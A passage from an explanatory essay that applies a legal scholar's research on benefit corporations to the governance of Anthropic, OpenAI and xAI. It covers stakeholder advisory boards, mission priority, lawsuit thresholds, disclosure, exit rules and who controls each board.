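| New York | 245 | 2,170 |
| Oregon | 96 | 433 |
| West Virginia | 94 | 160 |
| Colorado | 87 | 3,057 |
| Minnesota | 52 | 87 |
| Connecticut | 45 | 350 |

Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Nevada's early lead may have come from a box on its standard incorporation form that some founders may have ticked without understanding it. Only about 1,000 of Colorado's companies were in good standing in April 2026, though that is still more than ten times its 2015 figure. Several other states' records don't clearly separate active companies from inactive ones. Oregon also lists over 3,000 benefit LLCs, up from 590. B Lab had not been encouraging states to adopt that form, because it thought ordinary LLCs were flexible enough.

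Murray was right that it was too early to name a winner, and Colorado was not among the states he listed as leaders. The number of companies supports his view that the stakes were low, since 7,000 is still tiny compared with the country's millions of ordinary corporations. But the stakes may be higher for state revenue, because Delaware's fees rise with a company's size and a few very large PBCs could pay more than thousands of small ones.

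State legislatures show little sign of racing one another. The benefit corporation form is now available in 42 states and the District of Columbia, up from 30 states and the District in October 2015. The Grunin Center recorded only three social enterprise bills in 2025. Indiana passed one, creating a status for organisations that employ and train people who face barriers to work. Mississippi rejected a benefit corporation bill for the ninth year running, and Rhode Island considered repealing its L3C law. The center can't yet tell whether legislatures have lost interest or most states already have the laws they want.

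The missing lists also make Murray's reporting study hard to repeat in Delaware, where it would matter most. A researcher there would have trouble finding all the PBCs, and many of them would have no duty to make their reports public.

### Can stakeholders have a say?

Most benefit corporation laws let a company give outside stakeholders the right to sue, but in 2016 Murray knew of no company that had done so. He thought most never would, because lawsuits could disrupt their business.

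Murray (2017) proposed another way to involve stakeholders in *Adopting stakeholder advisory boards*. Belmont University described the proposal as a new governance framework for social enterprises that would expand stakeholders' participation and power. He discussed it on campus along with his research on the social enterprise market, according to Belmont News & Achievements' *Murray Discusses Recent Academic Articles at Faculty-Author Talk*. The law professor Eric Franklin Amarante later published a response to one of Murray's talks, *Commentary to Professor Murray's Presentation* (2020), in a Tennessee business law journal. Morrissey (2021) discusses similar bodies in *The Promise of Stakeholder Advisory Councils*.

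An advisory board normally has no vote on what a company does, but it can be heard before a decision, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterwards. Advisory boards fit Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout's theory that directors mediate among everyone who contributes to a company. Murray had discussed this theory in his study of benefit reports and thought it was probably the closest match for benefit corporation law. Directors can mediate better if they hear directly from employees or neighbours than if they have to guess what those people want.

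One objection is that directors can ignore advice. Murray's own data support this objection, since 92 of the 100 companies he checked had no report to show even though the law required one. McDonnell (2018) favoured a stronger remedy, arguing that companies should give stakeholders votes, in whatever way suits each business, and that lawmakers should encourage this through taxes and regulation. Votes are harder to ignore, but investors and founders would have to give up some control, so fewer companies are likely to volunteer.

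Murray's earlier work suggests a partial reply to the objection. He argued in 2014 that a standard can influence well-meaning directors even if no court enforces it, and advice might do the same. Advice could also provide evidence for a lawsuit. For example, if an advisory board had warned MPower's directors in writing about the people the deal affected, a plaintiff could have used the warning to argue that the directors had not informed themselves properly. The plaintiff would still have to be a shareholder with a large enough stake.

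## How do his arguments apply to AI companies?

Murray has made no known public statement about AI companies, so this section applies his published arguments to them. He might well disagree with the conclusions.

Three leading AI developers have used the legal forms he studied. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), and xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation for about a year. His complaint about unranked goals applies to Anthropic, and xAI's history shows that a company can drop the status quietly. But at Anthropic and OpenAI, the power to choose directors probably matters more than the duties that most concerned him.

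### How are the three companies set up?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, states its specific benefit in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named four trustees, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; the fifth seat was empty.

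Anthropic's seven founders also hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three of the board's seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, so in practice the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

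Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for their Nasdaq debut on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since October 2025 its business has been a PBC controlled by that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*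 (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The group still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, though much better than the original plan.

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in March 2023. The Decoder reported that xAI's stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", the same general benefit as in the model legislation. State records show that xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)* now lists xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

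The table gives short answers to the questions Murray asked about benefit corporations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI (until 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal comes first? | None | The mission, but only in safety and security decisions | None stated |
| Who can sue over the mission? | Owners of $2 million in stock | Owners of 2 percent of the stock | Directors and large shareholders |
| Benefit report | Every two years, to shareholders | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to the public |
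| Who else has a formal say? | The trust, and employees on a few matters | The Foundation | Nobody known |
| How can it leave the form? | Board approval and a majority vote, unless the charter requires more | Board approval and a majority vote, unless the charter requires more | It has already left |

### Does the mission come first?

Murray worried about zero-sum decisions, and Anthropic's directors would face one if they had to decide whether to release a profitable model that might be dangerous. Delaware law would require them to balance competing interests but does not rank those interests, so it would not settle the matter. After the MPower ruling, a court would probably accept either choice if the directors were informed and had no personal stake.

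His remedy was to put the specific benefit first. That might resolve very little at Anthropic, because its specific benefit is almost as broad as the general benefit he found too vague. A director could sincerely argue that humanity is better off if a careful company releases the model before a careless one does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Kreps added that someone immersed in that world might not know how to measure public benefit.

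OpenAI has something closer to Murray's rule. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), its directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. This covers fewer decisions than Murray's rule would, but directors may find it easier to follow because they must ignore shareholders' financial interests. It is hard to determine which decisions are covered, though, because some, such as setting a launch date, can be both commercial and safety decisions.

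The restructuring went ahead with this rule in place. That is some evidence that investors will accept having their interests come second, at least for some decisions in a company they expect to grow very fast.

### What have the companies set aside for the public?

Murray also wanted commitments that a court could easily check, such as a minimum level of charitable giving. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anyone can check a figure like that, but the fund is Anthropic's own and the company chose the amount, whereas Murray wanted the law to set a minimum.

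The OpenAI Foundation's stake resembles his other proposal, the partial asset lock, because a charity owns about a quarter of the company, but it would work differently in a sale. In the two-offer illustration, shareholders lost money to the lock only if the buyer ended the mission, which made the lower bid more attractive. A charity with a 26 percent stake would be paid by either buyer. It would receive $26 million from the $100 million bid and $20.8 million from the $80 million bid, so choosing the lower bid to save the mission would cost it $5.2 million.

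Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, has a similar worry about OpenAI. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board. Anthropic's trust would gain nothing from a higher bid, because its share has no economic rights.

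### Who can sue, and what can outsiders find out?

Since Anthropic went public, shareholders need far less stock to sue its directors over how they balance the company's goals. While it was private, they needed 2 percent of its stock, worth $19.3 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026. Now they need $2 million of stock, or roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price.

A charity worried about AI safety could plausibly raise that much. This weakens Murray's objection that the law leaves enforcement to shareholders, since a determined group of outsiders can now buy enough shares to sue. The charity would still have little to gain financially and would have to overcome the statute's protection for informed and disinterested directors. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety could sue in the same way.

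OpenAI is still private, so the 2 percent threshold for shareholder suits applies. The Foundation owns far more than that, but it has little reason to sue directors it can dismiss. The two attorneys general may be more useful. They have written commitments from OpenAI and no money in the company, so they don't have the conflict of interest that Murray saw in leaving enforcement to shareholders.

Delaware doesn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to publish its benefit report. This matters less for Anthropic now that anyone can buy a share and become entitled to the report. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, expects Anthropic to disclose much more as a result of its listing, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. Even so, Anthropic could give investors full financial accounts without measuring whether it benefits humanity.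 OpenAI doesn't yet face the disclosure rules for listed companies. Aprill said it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to make so little public.

xAI had stricter obligations on paper. Nevada required an outside assessment every year and a published report, according to The Decoder. CNBC reported that xAI never published one. It may have owed only one, given how briefly it held the status, but the result is in keeping with the low reporting rate Murray found.

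### Do outsiders have a voice?

Anthropic's trust is stronger than the stakeholder advisory boards Murray proposed, because it can elect directors. But it doesn't represent stakeholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic seeks trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and the trustees elect their own successors. The post also notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public.

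The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to oversee such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic's filing does give employees a vote, through a class of stock for employees other than the founders. The stock has no economic rights and votes only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the only stakeholders with votes of their own could use them against the trust, which is meant to protect the mission. McDonnell's argument for giving stakeholders votes works best when they care more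 about the mission than investors do, which isn't guaranteed for employees of AI companies because they often own shares too.

### How easily can a company leave?

The model legislation requires a two-thirds vote to drop benefit corporation status. That is a low barrier for a private company with a few large owners, who may not have to announce the vote. CNBC reported that in May 2025, a year after xAI dropped its status, Musk's lawyer still described the company as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

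Leaving would be harder for Anthropic. The founders' 50.1 percent alone would be enough under Delaware's default rule, unless the charter requires more, but the board would have to approve the change first. The trust elects at least three of the seven directors and has a say over a fourth. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its special share. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. At OpenAI, the Foundation could dismiss directors who proposed leaving.

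### Does control of the board matter more?

Murray mostly proposes telling directors what to do or giving someone a way to complain. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied more on deciding who the directors will be.

Anthropic describes the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the unusual challenges of very powerful AI. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), the company's outside lawyers defend it as a way to put experts in AI and ethics in charge of electing most of the board. Trustees with no money at stake should find it easier to resist investors. The founders do have a large financial stake, but Anthropic defends their votes on the ground that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, though each has pledged to give away 80 percent.

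OpenAI argues that its structure keeps the mission central because the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and both have the same mission. The Foundation also plans to fund work to make society more resilient to AI's risks.

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that such structures change much. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind, whose parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation. She concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", because building AI takes so much capital that they must keep raising money. Most of the companies Murray studied were small and had raised little from outside investors, so he had less reason to consider this pressure.

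Anthropic's finances give some support to Lévesque's explanation. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company was not short of cash, with $131 billion on hand, but it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The comparison of the three companies is weaker evidence, because they might behave alike simply from competing for the same customers and staff, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its trust.

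In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see a risk to both investors and the mission when guardians can override investors to protect a company's mission. Murray, by contrast, worried that too few people could enforce a mission. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, counts only three for-profit structures that have had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Murray wrote a teaching case about Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought its parent company, Unilever, over its social mission.

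OpenAI's board used such power on November 17, 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, had prompted the firing. Murray's priority rule would have made little difference, because it guides directors who are unsure what to do, and these directors had made their decision but could not enforce it.

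Fried argues that becoming a PBC did not solve OpenAI's underlying problem. The Foundation can still dismiss the whole board, and staff and investors could still resist. The safety committee's power to stop a release is narrower, and using it might provoke less resistance than firing a chief executive. But under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group only recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule him to stop a release he had approved.

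If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust, a similar revolt at Anthropic might not break any rules. The founders' special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust, whose share does not expire, to run Anthropic after that. He thinks the trustees look well suited to corporate governance but less suited to AI safety.
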